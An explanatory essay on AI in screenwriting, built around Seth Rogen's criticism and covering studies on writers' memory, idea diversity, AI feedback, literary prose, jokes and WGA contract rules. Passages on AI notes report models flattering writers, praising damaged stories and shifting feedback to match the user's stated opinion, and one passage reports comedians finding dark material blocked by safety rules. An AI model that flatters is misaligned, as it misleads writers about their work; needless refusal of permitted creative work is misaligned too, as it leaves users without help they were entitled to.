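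Some writers object that they aren't trying to discover anything. One fiction author in Gotham Ghostwriters' survey, who uses AI daily, has ideas for at least 60 books and can write about one a year by hand. The author said, "I want to explore all these worlds in my head." That wish is understandable, and Rogen's fondness for writing isn't an argument against it. But if Leavitt is right, a writer who has only an idea for a book doesn't yet fully know the story, and a model that turns the idea into text will determine most of what happens in that world before the author has explored it.

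The process argument is strong against skipping all of the work but much weaker against skipping some of it. It is also mainly about the writer. If the writer learned nothing from writing a scene, a viewer who enjoys it is worse off only if learning would have made the scene better, which is a question about the quality of the text.

### One scene, four writers

Suppose four screenwriters set out to write the same three-page scene, in which two sisters who haven't spoken for six years meet at a coroner's office to identify their father.

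Ann uses AI for research. She had pictured an attendant pulling back a sheet, and she asks a model whether that is what happens. According to its answer, many offices show relatives a photograph instead. She phones an office to check, since models' answers are still sometimes made up. With the fact confirmed, she changes the scene so that a clerk slides a photograph across the desk face down, and the sisters argue about which of them has to turn it over. The model supplied the fact, but Ann thought of the argument and wrote every line, so she is still writing, just as a writer who calls a retired policeman for information is.

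Ben writes the scene himself and then asks a model for notes. The reply lists five problems, including that the older sister forgives the younger one too quickly, and suggests a line about the funeral bill to slow this down. Ben ignores four of the problems and hates the line. But the forgiveness bothers him too, and when he tries to delay it, he realizes that the older sister hasn't forgiven anybody and only wants to get back to her car. He spends two more days on the scene. The model drew his attention to the forgiveness, but he made every decision about what the sisters do. Rogen's complaint would begin to apply to Ben only if he pasted in the line about the funeral bill and kept pasting in the model's suggestions after that.

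Some researchers are building software for writers like Ben. In *DuoDrama*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) drew on work with nine professional screenwriters to design a system meant to help writers reflect on a draft. It comments from the characters' perspectives and from that of the whole story.

Carla gives a model the premise and asks for a first draft. In the draft, the sisters weep, remember a fishing trip and embrace. Over four days, Carla cuts the fishing trip and the embrace, moves the scene to the parking lot and rewrites every line, until none of the model's sentences are left. She has been writing, and "you're not writing" applies only to the minute when the model produced the draft. Hollywood writers do similar, respected work when they take over somebody else's weak script.

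But Carla started from the model's choices and replaced only the ones she noticed. In her finished scene, the older sister still speaks first and both daughters still loved their dead father, because the draft was written that way and she never thought to question it. Ann started with an empty page, so she had to decide whether the daughters loved him. Carla has done real work, but she may have missed the discovery that would have made the scene her own.

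Dev asks for a finished scene, reads six versions, picks the fourth, changes the father's name and sends it to a producer. He chose the premise, the version and a name, while the model supplied what the sisters want, what they hide from each other and how the scene ends. Choosing well takes taste and is valuable, but a producer who reads six scripts and buys the right one doesn't usually claim to have written it. "You're not writing" is accurate about Dev, however good the scene is.

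Gotham Ghostwriters' figures give a rough idea of how common each of these kinds of writer is, at least outside Hollywood. Among AI users, 71% search with it, as Ann did, 51% have it look for flaws, as Ben did, and 63% edit text it produced, as Carla did. Only 7% admit to publishing its text mostly unchanged, so Rogen's remark, read strictly, applies to few people. The 63% are harder to judge because "edit" can mean four days of work, as it did for Carla, or ten minutes of changing adjectives, which would make the writer more like Dev.

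### What sets Goldberg's and O'Hara's help apart from a chatbot's

Rogen works with Goldberg, so he writes fewer of the words in his scripts than he would alone. Some of the lines in *The Studio* may also be by the late Catherine O'Hara, who played the ousted head of the studio. Rogen told The New York Times in June that she sent him scenes she had rewritten.

Nobody thinks this makes Rogen less of a writer, so a person can take words from somebody else, sometimes a whole scene of them, and still be a writer. If taking them from a model is worse, some difference between O'Hara and the model must explain why.

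The best candidate is that when O'Hara rewrote a scene, somebody went through the process. She had to play the part on camera, so she had good reason to work out what her character would say and cut what she wouldn't. Rogen and Goldberg write all of a script between them, with help from their actors, but nobody went through that process for most of Dev's scene. This also explains why hiring a ghostwriter seems less strange than what Dev did, even though the client writes no more than Dev.

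Whether a scene comes from O'Hara or ChatGPT matters more for the script than for the person who receives it. If writing matters because the writer finds out what the story is, a finished scene from O'Hara spared Rogen that work just as one from ChatGPT would have. But while they were making the series, he could ask her why she had changed something, and her answer would have come from her thinking at the time. A model can also give reasons when asked, though they may have little to do with how it produced the scene.

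A good partner also disagrees. Goldberg can reject a joke and refuse to put his name to it, and Rogen then has to persuade him or give it up. Models have a reputation for agreeing with users, and screenwriters in the two-week study stopped using AI for some tasks partly because its answers were too accommodating. But the difference between models and people is one of degree. Many people have friends who like everything they write, and another writer in the study valued the model because it could "refute me" on points of science fiction.

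In the 2025 interviews, 12 of the 18 AI users told Tang and colleagues that AI lacks the authentic experience that gives a script its emotion. One complained that it depicts a father's love as both people smiling happily. Miller Rogen made a similar point at Cannes when she doubted that anybody could feed what her family had been through into AI. Experience was a good reason to want O'Hara's help in particular, but requiring it of every collaborator would also rule out many people.

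Professionals who try these tools often want to do the writing themselves, much as Rogen does ("I like writing"), but they still use the tools. An expert scriptwriter who tested *Script2Screen* (2025), which presents dialogue in audiovisual form to help writers revise it, was glad of the help and praised the tool for not taking over. The scriptwriter said that makers of other programs are surprised to learn that "writers don't want a program to write for them".

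### What using it does to the writer

If writing is partly a way of thinking, people who hand it over should remember less of the result and feel less attached to it. The best-known test of this is an essay experiment from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 people into three groups of 18, who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Each person used the same method for three sessions while electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity, a technique called electroencephalography (EEG). Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without tools and those who had written without tools used ChatGPT.

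The clearest result is about memory. According to passages from the paper reproduced in the critical blog post *Seriously?*, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users failed to quote correctly from the essay they had written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. Even with so few people, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries.

According to the same blog post, the participants asked ChatGPT to write the essay 97 times, to give guidance or clarification 43 times, and to discuss or answer something 39 times. Many of them were doing what Dev did, so it isn't surprising that they couldn't quote sentences they hadn't written. In a way, the finding supports Rogen, because their poor recall suggests that they weren't really writing. We can't infer much from it about Ann or Ben.

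On average, the ChatGPT group also felt the least ownership of their essays, and the group without tools felt the most. But 9 of the 18 ChatGPT users claimed full ownership. They may have asked ChatGPT for less than the others did, or they may have felt that requesting an essay made it theirs.

The brain recordings got most of the headlines and are the weakest part of the study. Kosmyna and colleagues measured how strongly the signals at different electrodes were related, which they took as a sign of how engaged the brain was. These links were strongest in people who wrote without tools, weaker in those who used a search engine and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. They coined the term "cognitive debt" for the downside they believed they had found.

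Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, raised many objections to the MIT study. They calculated that a design like this one needs about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. The MIT team seems to have run as many as 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes without making clear how it chose them or how it allowed for the false alarms that so many tests produce. The pattern was also less consistent than the summary suggests, since the ChatGPT users showed more significant links than the people without tools in one frequency band. Weaker links don't necessarily mean less thinking, because a change of strategy or a lack of motivation can also alter them.

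Stanković and colleagues also doubt that reciting a sentence is a good measure of learning, and they seem right, since a writer can forget the wording of an essay and remember its argument. The MIT team also asked participants about their arguments but didn't report the results. The critics' strongest point is that the search-engine group could quote its essays as well as the group without tools. If all outside help weakened recall, the search-engine group should have done worse. The loss seems to come from having someone or something else compose the text, rather than from getting help.

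The fourth session is more useful because it bears on when a writer should bring in AI. According to the paper's summary, people who wrote unaided for three sessions and then got ChatGPT remembered their essays better than those who made the opposite switch. That would favor Ben's practice of using the model after writing a draft. But only 18 people took part, they were writing on topics they had seen before, and the paper's accounts of which group quoted more accurately conflict. Drafting first is a reasonable guess for a writer to act on, but the evidence is too weak to call it a finding.

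Theater and film professionals had given a similar answer about ownership three years earlier. In *Co-Writing Screenplays and Theatre Scripts with Language Models* (2022), 15 of them wrote scripts with Dramatron, an early system that produced plot, characters and dialogue. More than half of the 13 who filled in a questionnaire afterwards felt that they did not own the result. As experienced writers, they knew what owning a script is like, and the system did much of the composing.

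Whether regular use wears down a writer's skill is harder to find out, because it would take months and a comparison group. Among the 19 professionals in the two-week study, one thought the model's dry, structural answers had dulled their ear for rhythm and mood, two said they used it to fill in the word count, and another said they had become "so lazy" about reading source material that they now had the model summarize it. Others reported gains. One said they had become better at structure by repeatedly judging the model's suggestions, and another said they wrote more freely because the model helped with the difficult first steps. These are the impressions of people who had agreed to write with AI, and Tang and colleagues had no group writing without it, so the study can't show whether anyone's scripts got better or worse.

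The stronger evidence on skill comes from students. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that prompts people to reflect on their AI use, summarizes an analysis of 3.2 million real exchanges between students and tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems it could solve for them, and they later did worse on a supervised test of what they had retained, where they couldn't cheat. The findings may apply less well to screenwriters, because most of them chose their trade, while many students would happily skip schoolwork.

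*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students' habits, raises the concern that a student who hands a task to AI gets less practice at it, finds it harder the next time and so hands it over again. The researchers haven't shown that this happens. They did find that older students and those with more AI experience weren't necessarily more careful, so people may not simply grow out of careless use.

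If there is such a spiral, it should do the least harm to somebody like Rogen, who has written for decades and wouldn't forget how a scene works if he used a model. Beginners are at greater risk, because most writers learn by producing bad first drafts and finding out why they are bad, and a model can now let them skip many of those drafts. Some of the professionals in the two-week study had seen this danger and stopped giving the model the tasks they considered central to their craft, even when using it would have been quicker.

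## How AI's ideas, notes and drafts compare with people's

Screenwriters who do the central work themselves still ask models for other kinds of help, and whether that is wise depends on how good the help is. In May, Rogen couldn't see what AI was supposed to do for a writer, and in June he ranked its feedback below that of the worst person you know. Researchers have tested models on ideas, notes and finished text, and the results vary widely by task. Most of the tests used stories much shorter than a film.

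### Ideas that help each writer and narrow the set

In the best-known experiment on ideas, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in a jungle or on another planet. One group wrote alone, a second could ask GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for one three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories, and Doshi and Hauser published the results in 2024 as *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*.

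Raters found the stories from the five-idea group about 8% more novel than those of people who wrote alone, and also more enjoyable and better written. Most of the gain went to people who had done badly on a separate creativity test. Those who had done well gained little, so a writer with Rogen's experience would probably gain less from the same help.

But the stories that people wrote with AI ideas also resembled one another more. Ratings can rise even as stories become more alike, because readers rate each story on its own. Suppose three people write about the sea. On their own, they write about a seasick cook, a mutiny over a cat and a grandmother who swims the Channel, and readers give the stories 3, 4 and 5 points. If a model instead offers all three the idea of an old map that glows at night, they might each write a good story about it and get 5 points. The average would rise from 4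 to 5, but all three stories would be about the same map.

Researchers usually measure variety with software that turns each story into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Stories with similar content get similar lists. The software then compares every pair:

variety of n stories = average of (1 − similarity) over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs

If every story is about the glowing map, each similarity is close to 1 and the variety is close to 0, however good the stories are.

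*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes Doshi and Hauser's result as a social dilemma, in which each writer gains but the group loses. Individual writers may also bear some of that loss. A producer who reads forty scripts in a month won't find the fifth glowing map novel, so the advantage should shrink as more writers ask AI for the same help.

Other experiments have had similar results. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) summarizes three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev, in which human essays added roughly two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4. A model computes the same probabilities whenever it gets the same request, so many users receive variations on the most probable response. The randomness in picking tokens often changes the wording more than the story.

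Switching to another company's model may not add much variety. According to *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), an overview of research on variety in models' output, repeated answers from one model converge on the same ideas, and models trained independently by different companies also resemble one another. In an example from *Echoes in AI* (2025), GPT-4 continued a Kafka short story from its opening several times, and its endings were conventional and much alike, whereas Kafka's was unusual.

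### Where a person makes the most difference

Some of this sameness seems to come from how people use the tools. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extends Doshi and Hauser's experiment. The researchers had a model write 300 plots as ten different characters, checked that the plots varied, and then let people write with or without them. They concluded that the loss of variety may come from everybody using AI in the same way, rather than from a limit of the technology. That is encouraging for companies that design writing tools, but it helps less when someone opens ChatGPT and asks for a thriller, because nobody is making sure that the next person gets a different one.

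In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), Li, Hu and colleagues divided story writing into six steps: plan, write, review, revise, review again and revise again. Each step went to a different person or to a model, working from the previous step's output, as in the game of telephone. The 333 participants and the models produced 427 stories, counting drafts and revisions. Other people without special expertise rated the stories for creativity.

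All-AI chains produced more creative but less varied stories than all-human chains. Li and colleagues then put people into just one role in an AI chain. When a person planned the story, the results were as creative as the all-AI stories and more varied. When a person revised it, the results were more varied but less creative. Having a person only write the draft or only review it made much less difference to variety.

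The reason seems to be that models mostly kept and elaborated what they received, while people more often cut story elements or changed them beyond recognition. An odd idea at the start therefore survived the later AI steps. This fits badly with Tang and colleagues' report that every screenwriter in their study who had asked a model for a goal or an idea was satisfied with the result. But each writer could judge only their own script, so they could not see a loss of variety across scripts.

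Li and colleagues had only about two dozen chains for each arrangement, and their contributors weren't screenwriters, but an older experiment had a similar result. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024), people wrote stories without AI on one day and with it on the next, under different divisions of labor. The score for how similar the stories' genres were rose from 0.53 for unaided writing to about 0.59 when AI took over the ideas and outline. It didn't rise significantly when people still took part in those steps. The more creative work the AI did, the less the stories drew on personal experience, which supports Miller Rogen's doubt about feeding a family's life into a program.

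In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), networks of people, of AI or of both produced stories over many rounds. The AI-only network had the most varied stories at first but steadily lost variety, and by the end the mixed network's stories were the most varied. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that earlier studies covered only a small number of fixed arrangements of people, models and tasks, so it is too early to treat any of this as settled.

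AI can help a writer who is short of ideas, and Rogen was wrong if he meant that it can't. On this evidence, the safest way to use it is to start with an idea and let the model elaborate, which is the reverse of having an "instinct" to use AI.

### Coverage from a program

Script readers have good reason to worry about AI, because much of their job is summarizing. RightsTech's *Hollywood Script Readers Fear AI* (2025), which excerpts an article in the trade paper Variety, reports that agents and assistants at the talent agency WME already use a program called ScriptSense to sort submissions. A producer writing in The Ankler, a Hollywood newsletter, estimates the time saved at about three hours a script, on roughly ten scripts a week.

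In 2025, Hollywood's professional script readers, who call themselves story analysts, compared coverage by people with coverage from several AI programs. They ran the test under the Editors Guild, the union that represents those with full-time jobs. Reporter Gene Maddaus said in Variety's podcast episode *AI Vs. Script Readers* (2025) that the programs wrote loglines as well as people did, and perhaps better. He said their summaries were passable but somewhat worse than a professional's, and that people beat the programs "hands down" at notes and at judging whether a script had anything new in it.

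The testers were judging software that might replace them, which makes their verdict a little less reliable. It is still believable because they gave the software credit for its loglines, which biased testers would have had no reason to do.

TheWrap got a similar impression from Quilty, a tool sold to studios as a way to make scripts better and films more bankable. Quilty scored *Christy*, a boxing drama that flopped, above *Sinners*, *Barbie* and *Die Hard*. Box office is a fair test of Quilty because the product is meant to predict it. It is a poor test of a reader's taste, since good scripts can lose money and bad ones can make a fortune.

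### What AI notes get wrong

Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Help Me Write a Story*, damaged stories on purpose so that they would know in advance what was wrong with them and could find out why the notes disappoint. They took 326 very short stories and made three faulty versions of each, by deleting a sentence, by swapping two neighboring sentences, or by translating the text into German and back ten times. Eight models, all now old, gave notes on the results. Three people then judged each of 1,920 sets of notes.

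On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4's notes scored 0.94 for being specific to the story and 0.83 for suggesting changes that would improve it. They scored 0.76 for addressing the biggest problem and 0.59 for fixing the damage deliberately done to the story. The models spotted clumsy language more easily than missing events or events in the wrong order. This seriously limits their usefulness to a screenwriter, because a missing event early in a film can ruin the ending, while a clumsy sentence is easy for a friend to spot.

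Notes scored 0.72 for finding a text's biggest problem when the request asked for a list and included a reminder of the kinds of fault to look for. They scored 0.44 when the request was simply to find the one problem in the text. A writer who wants to know a draft's main problem may do better to ask for ten problems and pick one.

*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) includes an example of a bad note. In a five-sentence story, a couple find a stray dog, advertise for its owner without success and keep the dog. A model's note was that it was unclear why they would post an ad if they ended up keeping the dog. The note is specific and sounds thoughtful, but it misses that the couple kept the dog after failing to find its owner.

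Stahl and colleagues tried to train such faults away. For each story, their model wrote eight sets of notes, and three scoring programs graded every set on whether it found the main problem, fitted this particular story and offered a usable change. The training then made the better sets more probable, according to how far each stood above the average of its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

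The scoring programs were trained on human judgments that Rashkin and colleagues collected. After training, small models with freely available weights gave notes that both human and AI judges preferred to those of Google's much better-known Gemini 2.5 Flash. The usability of the suggestions influenced the judges most. So at least some of the problems with AI notes come from what companies have trained their models to do, and better training can reduce them. However, the longest stories in the test averaged 735 words, and a producer has to give notes on a whole film.

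### Flattery, and the worst person you know

Models also praise flawed stories. Rashkin and colleagues told the models to call a story perfect if they found nothing wrong with it. GPT-4 called a quarter of the stories perfect, but only 40% of those were undamaged originals, compared with the 25% expected from picking stories at random. Gemini 1.5 Pro called far fewer stories perfect and was right about half the time.

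Models also adjust their feedback to match the user's opinion. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues asked AI assistants to comment on poems and arguments. The comments on the same text were more positive when the user claimed to like it and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. Those assistants are old, but screenwriters in Tang and colleagues' two-week study complained of the same behavior in a newer one. A writer can't fix this by pretending to hate the script, because that just makes the feedback more negative.

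Rogen compared AI with the worst person you know, which is a lower standard than a professional reader. There seems to be no published study in which amateurs and a model give notes on the same fiction and writers judge which notes help more. Rashkin and colleagues came close, because their judges wrote their own comments before seeing the model's. The judges found nothing wrong more often than the models did, and otherwise tended to mention spelling, grammar and coherence, while the models commented more on style and on things to add or remove. But the researchers compared only the kinds of comments, not how useful they were.

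The closest evidence comes from *Writing With Machines and Peers* (2025), in which students received comments on argumentative essays from both AI and classmates. The students valued AI for the amount and speed of its feedback. They found their classmates better at grasping tone, flow and what a writer was trying to do, but some classmates hadn't read the whole essay. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026) describes Writor, a purpose-built AI tutor that people preferred to other AI tools but ranked below human sources of feedback.

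Taken literally, Rogen's claim is probably false. The worst person you know might skim your script, miss that the father's death makes no sense and tell you it was great, whereas a decent model would at least give you a list of notes. But a person's reaction is useful even if they have no skill. If a friend with terrible taste gets bored on page 30, you learn that the page bored somebody, while a model can only predict that it might. Comedy writers especially depend on hearing whether people laugh, so it's understandable that Rogen would prefer the friend's reaction.

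### Prose that readers prefer

AI does best in short passages of literary prose. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs in creative writing. The writers earned $75 for each passage of up to 450 words in which they imitated one of 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions, which contained 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage. The MFA writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared the passages in pairs, without knowing who or what had written them. No writer judged their own work.

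The researchers also fine-tuned, or further trained, a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe the events in each passage. They then trained that author's model to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. They left out the passages on which the writers' assignments were based, so the model couldn't recite them.

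Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than the preferences behind them. They divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. Because each reader chose between only two passages, this squares the ordinary odds. If p is the share of choices that went to AI:

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

The MFA readers' odds ratio of 0.13 for the quality of the prompted models' prose therefore means that they chose AI about 27% of the time. In the same terms, AI's share of the choices was:

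| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA writers | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| MFA writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

Fine-tuning made so much difference because an ordinary chatbot has a style of its own. The novelist Vauhini Vara, whom Chakrabarty and colleagues quote, calls ChatGPT's voice "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat". Putting twenty sample passages in a prompt gives a model a different style to imitate but leaves its internal numbers unchanged. Fine-tuning adjusts those numbers so that the model is likely to produce sentences like the author's. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, recognized 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.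 The process is also cheap. Training a model and generating enough raw text to fill a novel cost a median of $81 per author, though somebody would still have to edit that text into a book.

The MFA readers disliked the features that marked the prompted models' writing as AI, including clichés, but the general readers didn't seem to mind them. The general readers agreed with each other only slightly more than chance, so their preference for AI text is an average over very different tastes. They may have liked it partly because it was easy to read. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), readers found the AI text more readable than the human text about 70% of the time, and tended to assume that a person had written the more readable text.

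A New York Times quiz had a similar result. More than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and according to Chakrabarty and colleagues, 54% preferred the AI's. The claim that AI can't write a good page is no longer defensible. The models in the MFA study are now old, and newer ones may well do better from a prompt alone.

But the experiment favored AI more than it appears to. The MFA writers were imitating other authors, which they hadn't trained to do and which seldom produces anyone's best work. Each fine-tuned model also contributed only one passage. Most importantly, the instructions already included the events, which the researchers had taken from a passage by the real author, such as Atwood or Rushdie. The contestants had to put those events into words. The test therefore left out most of the planning, the step where a person in Li and colleagues' AI chains made the stories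 more varied without making them less creative.

### Jokes

Rogen mostly writes comedy, where failure is easier to notice. During the writers' strike, Fortune (2023) reported that Alan Alda and Mike Farrell had read out a new scene that ChatGPT wrote for their old series, M\*A\*S\*H. The scene wasn't terrible, but it wasn't very funny. Alda wondered why anyone needed a robot to interpret human feelings "when we already have studio executives who can do that". The joke would fit easily into *The Studio*, Rogen's series about Hollywood executives.

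For *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), Piotr Mirowski and colleagues held workshops at the Edinburgh Fringe and online with 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work. Most of them found the AI's material bland. One compared it to cruise-ship comedy from the 1950s, "but a bit less racist". They also complained that the models' safety rules blocked dark or sexual material.

AI does better when compared with amateurs. In *How funny is ChatGPT?* (2024), Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz gave the same joke-writing tasks to ordinary people and to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. Raters found ChatGPT funnier than 63% to 87% of the people, depending on the task, and it did best at insults. In a second test, its satirical headlines were about as funny as real ones from The Onion.

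The results are compatible because a good line and a comic scene require different things. A headline needs no character or build-up, and the reader supplies the context. A joke in *Superbad* often works because the audience has spent an hour learning what the boy telling it is afraid of. Both studies used models from 2023, so they don't measure how funny current models are.

### From a page to a screenplay

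Companies already sell AI tools that write much more than a page. C21Media's *Writing ‘due an AI update’ say co-creators of AI screenwriting tool Screenburn* (2026), from early December, describes a program whose makers promise scripts within hours and think traditional writing is overdue for a change. The experiments so far neither support nor refute this sales pitch.

A 110-page feature screenplay has about 20,000 words, so a 450-word passage is about 2% of it. A reader can judge the voice and the sentences from that passage, but can't tell whether the ending resolves what the opening set up or whether the villain's plan makes sense. The number of possible connections between scenes also grows much faster than the script's length. Fifty scenes make 1,225 pairs, and a change to any scene may spoil another far from it in the script. A model that writes fifty good scenes separately may therefore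 produce scenes that don't work together as a film.

Chakrabarty and colleagues used short passages partly because they thought in 2025 that models couldn't yet sustain plot, theme and quality over thousands of words, though they believed it was only a matter of time. For *The New Threshold of Creative Labor*, Sönmez and Gülay (2026) interviewed eight people in the Turkish film industry who had noticed the same weakness. The interviewees saw AI as a useful senior assistant with limits, including in writing plots in which one event causes the next and characters who change inwardly.

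The tests closest to screenwriting use scripts much shorter than a feature. In a contest run by the website No Film School, one team wrote script pages by hand, and the other rewrote pages produced by ChatGPT and Claude 3.5. No Film School's *The Results of the NFS AI vs. Human Screenwriting Challenge* reports that readers were "essentially split" on which pages were which. The AI team worked as Carla does, with a person rewriting a model's first draft, so the result shows that this method can work for ten pages.

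More recently, in *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), five readers compared 45 pairs of script episodes. One, a professional screenwriter, sometimes preferred the AI version to the human original. When readers preferred the human version, they complained most often about the AI's dialogue, and some also found more emotional force in the human scripts at key moments. Dialogue was also the task on which none of the screenwriters Tang and colleagues interviewed was satisfied with AI. Readers still make this complaint about newer methods, which suggests that old software isn't the only cause.

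Other researchers have built tests for scripts, but these too rely on short samples or on AI judges. *Beyond Direct Generation* (2025) had more than 20 Chinese television writers score AI scripts for 32 scenes, and *CML-Bench* (2025) had ten people rate excerpts from five films. *Plug-and-Play Dramaturge* (2025) compares whole scripts, but it uses language models as the judges, so it is unlikely to convince a writer who doubts that models can judge a script. No published test seems to have had people read complete AI and human feature scripts without knowing which was which.

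### What the label does to the reader

In most of these experiments, the readers didn't know which text came from AI. A film's audience might know, and that could change how much they enjoy it. The clean way to test this is to keep the text the same and change only the named author.

In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) collected readers' ratings of two stories of about 200 words by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They told some readers that the author was Claude, told others that it was "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", and gave the rest no name. Among the 254 readers whose answers counted, the average rating out of 7 was 4.52 when the stories were credited to Claude, 4.72 when they were credited to J. Taylor, and 4.37 when no author was named. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

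When a story was labelled as J. Taylor's, readers guessed that it had taken about 148 minutes to write, compared with about 6 when it was labelled as Claude's. Readers who imagined more work also enjoyed the story more, even among those who knew it was by AI. Signs of effort may make a story more enjoyable, or people who like a story may assume that somebody worked hard on it. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

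Readers who disliked AI were less willing to recommend a story with Claude's name on it, while those who liked AI showed little or no such reluctance. An average penalty near zero can hide a real one among some of the audience. The study was also too small to detect a slight overall penalty, and rating a free story out of 7 is very different from buying a cinema ticket.

Writers may be more troubled than readers to learn that they preferred an AI's text to a person's. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that after learning this, many writers no longer trusted themselves to tell good AI writing from human writing. Some began to doubt their own expertise, and some questioned their standards for good writing. Others pointed to the difference between how a person and a model produce a text, which is close to the argument Rogen made at Cannes.

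## Who counts as the writer under union, awards and copyright rules

Rogen can say that people who use AI shouldn't be writers, but he doesn't decide whether they get paid, credited or nominated. In Hollywood, a union contract governs pay and credit, the Academy decides which scripts are eligible for Oscars, and federal law determines what can be copyrighted. All three already covered AI when he spoke at Cannes. The Academy's rule came out 13 days before *Tangles* premiered, and the term of the writers' current contract began the day after the rule came out.

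### What the 2023 strike settled

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of American film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Fortune reported that many experts saw the AI terms of that September's settlement as a forerunner of other labor battles. Those terms form Article 72 of the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), the union's contract with the studios, which the WGA (2023) has published in full.

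Under Article 72, AI cannot be a "writer" because it isn't a person. The text it produces therefore isn't "literary material", the MBA's term for the treatments, scripts and other written work that earn a writer pay and credit. This definition mostly protects writers' pay. A writer's minimum fee depends partly on what the company supplies at the start, and rewriting an existing script pays less than writing a new one. Without the rule, a studio could quickly generate a poor script with AI, hand it to a writer and pay only for the rewrite.

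Article 72 prevents that saving. A company that gives a writer an AI draft must disclose where the draft came from. It can't treat the draft as "assigned material", which would lower the fee, or as "source material", such as a novel, which would affect the credit. The draft also can't disqualify the writer from "separated rights", the rights that the originator of a story keeps, which can include payment for sequels. According to the guild's guide, WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, the writer "would be treated as the first writer of the screenplay".

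The protections apply only to AI text that nobody has published or exploited before. A studio could have avoided them by publishing an AI story online and then hiring somebody to adapt it, as if it were a book, so the companies also had to promise not to publish AI text for that purpose.

Writers may use AI if the company consents, but they have to follow its policies. The company can't make a writer use a program like ChatGPT to write a script, though it can require the use of one that checks for plagiarism. In LAist's 2023 article *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry*, a writer who had studied AI for the guild described the permission as "us being open to the future" and said every writer he knew loathed AI.

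The companies had their own reasons to want a veto, since a studio wouldn't want to expose an unreleased script or use someone else's dialogue by accident. *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*, a WGA guide for members, warns that a public chatbot's terms may let its maker train on any script a user uploads, and that its answers may contain other people's copyrighted material.

Once the company has consented, written material that a writer prepares with AI, or that incorporates AI text, counts under Article 72 as literary material and not as something AI "produced". The article sets no minimum for how much the writer has to compose. Fortune's September 2023 summary, that AI cannot write or rewrite literary material, is therefore true only in that the contract attributes the result to the person.

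The duty to disclose is less clear for notes on a script. According to the guild's guide for members, companies must disclose AI-generated notes. But the relevant paragraph of Article 72 covers AI text that a company tells a writer to use "as the basis for writing literary material", and a studio might argue that a few complaints about the second act don't meet that description. The guild's reading seems fair when a writer has to rewrite a script to satisfy the notes, but the contract could have been clearer.

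### What the 2026 contract added

The current MBA runs from May 2, 2026 to May 1, 2030, and WGA members ratified it with 90.38% of the vote. It adds no credit rules for AI-assisted scripts, although some reports said it did. The signed memorandum from the WGA (2026) amends only the last paragraph of Article 72, which already obliged each company to meet the guild at least twice a year, on request, to discuss its use of AI.

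The memorandum did change what some credits pay, which may have added to the confusion, though the change is unrelated to AI. A television writer with a "Teleplay by" credit used to get about two-thirds of the fixed residuals (payments for reuse) that go with "Written by", and now gets all of them if nobody else has a story credit.

Under the new AI clause, which concerns training, a company must notify the guild in writing if it licenses scripts to an AI developer. The guild can then ask for a meeting about the license, "including remuneration, if any". This lets the guild raise the subject of payment but doesn't give it a right to be paid.

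The duty applies only if the developer is unaffiliated with the company and is paying it, and if the system is commercially available to the public and creates new material. A studio that trained a private model on its own scripts wouldn't have to give notice under this clause, although the guild could ask about the model at one of the twice-yearly meetings.

Both contracts leave the guild free to argue, in a separate dispute, that developers need permission to train on scripts. In October 2026, the guild's western branch joined briefs supporting The New York Times in its case against Microsoft and OpenAI. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new AI copyright lawsuits in November alone.

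The rules on who counts as a writer still date from 2023 and will probably stay the same until 2030. The WGA's negotiators accepted a four-year term in exchange for more money for the health fund, according to a guild question-and-answer page. That is a long time to keep definitions written in ChatGPT's first year, though a definition based on AI not being a person should remain valid longer than one based on AI writing badly.

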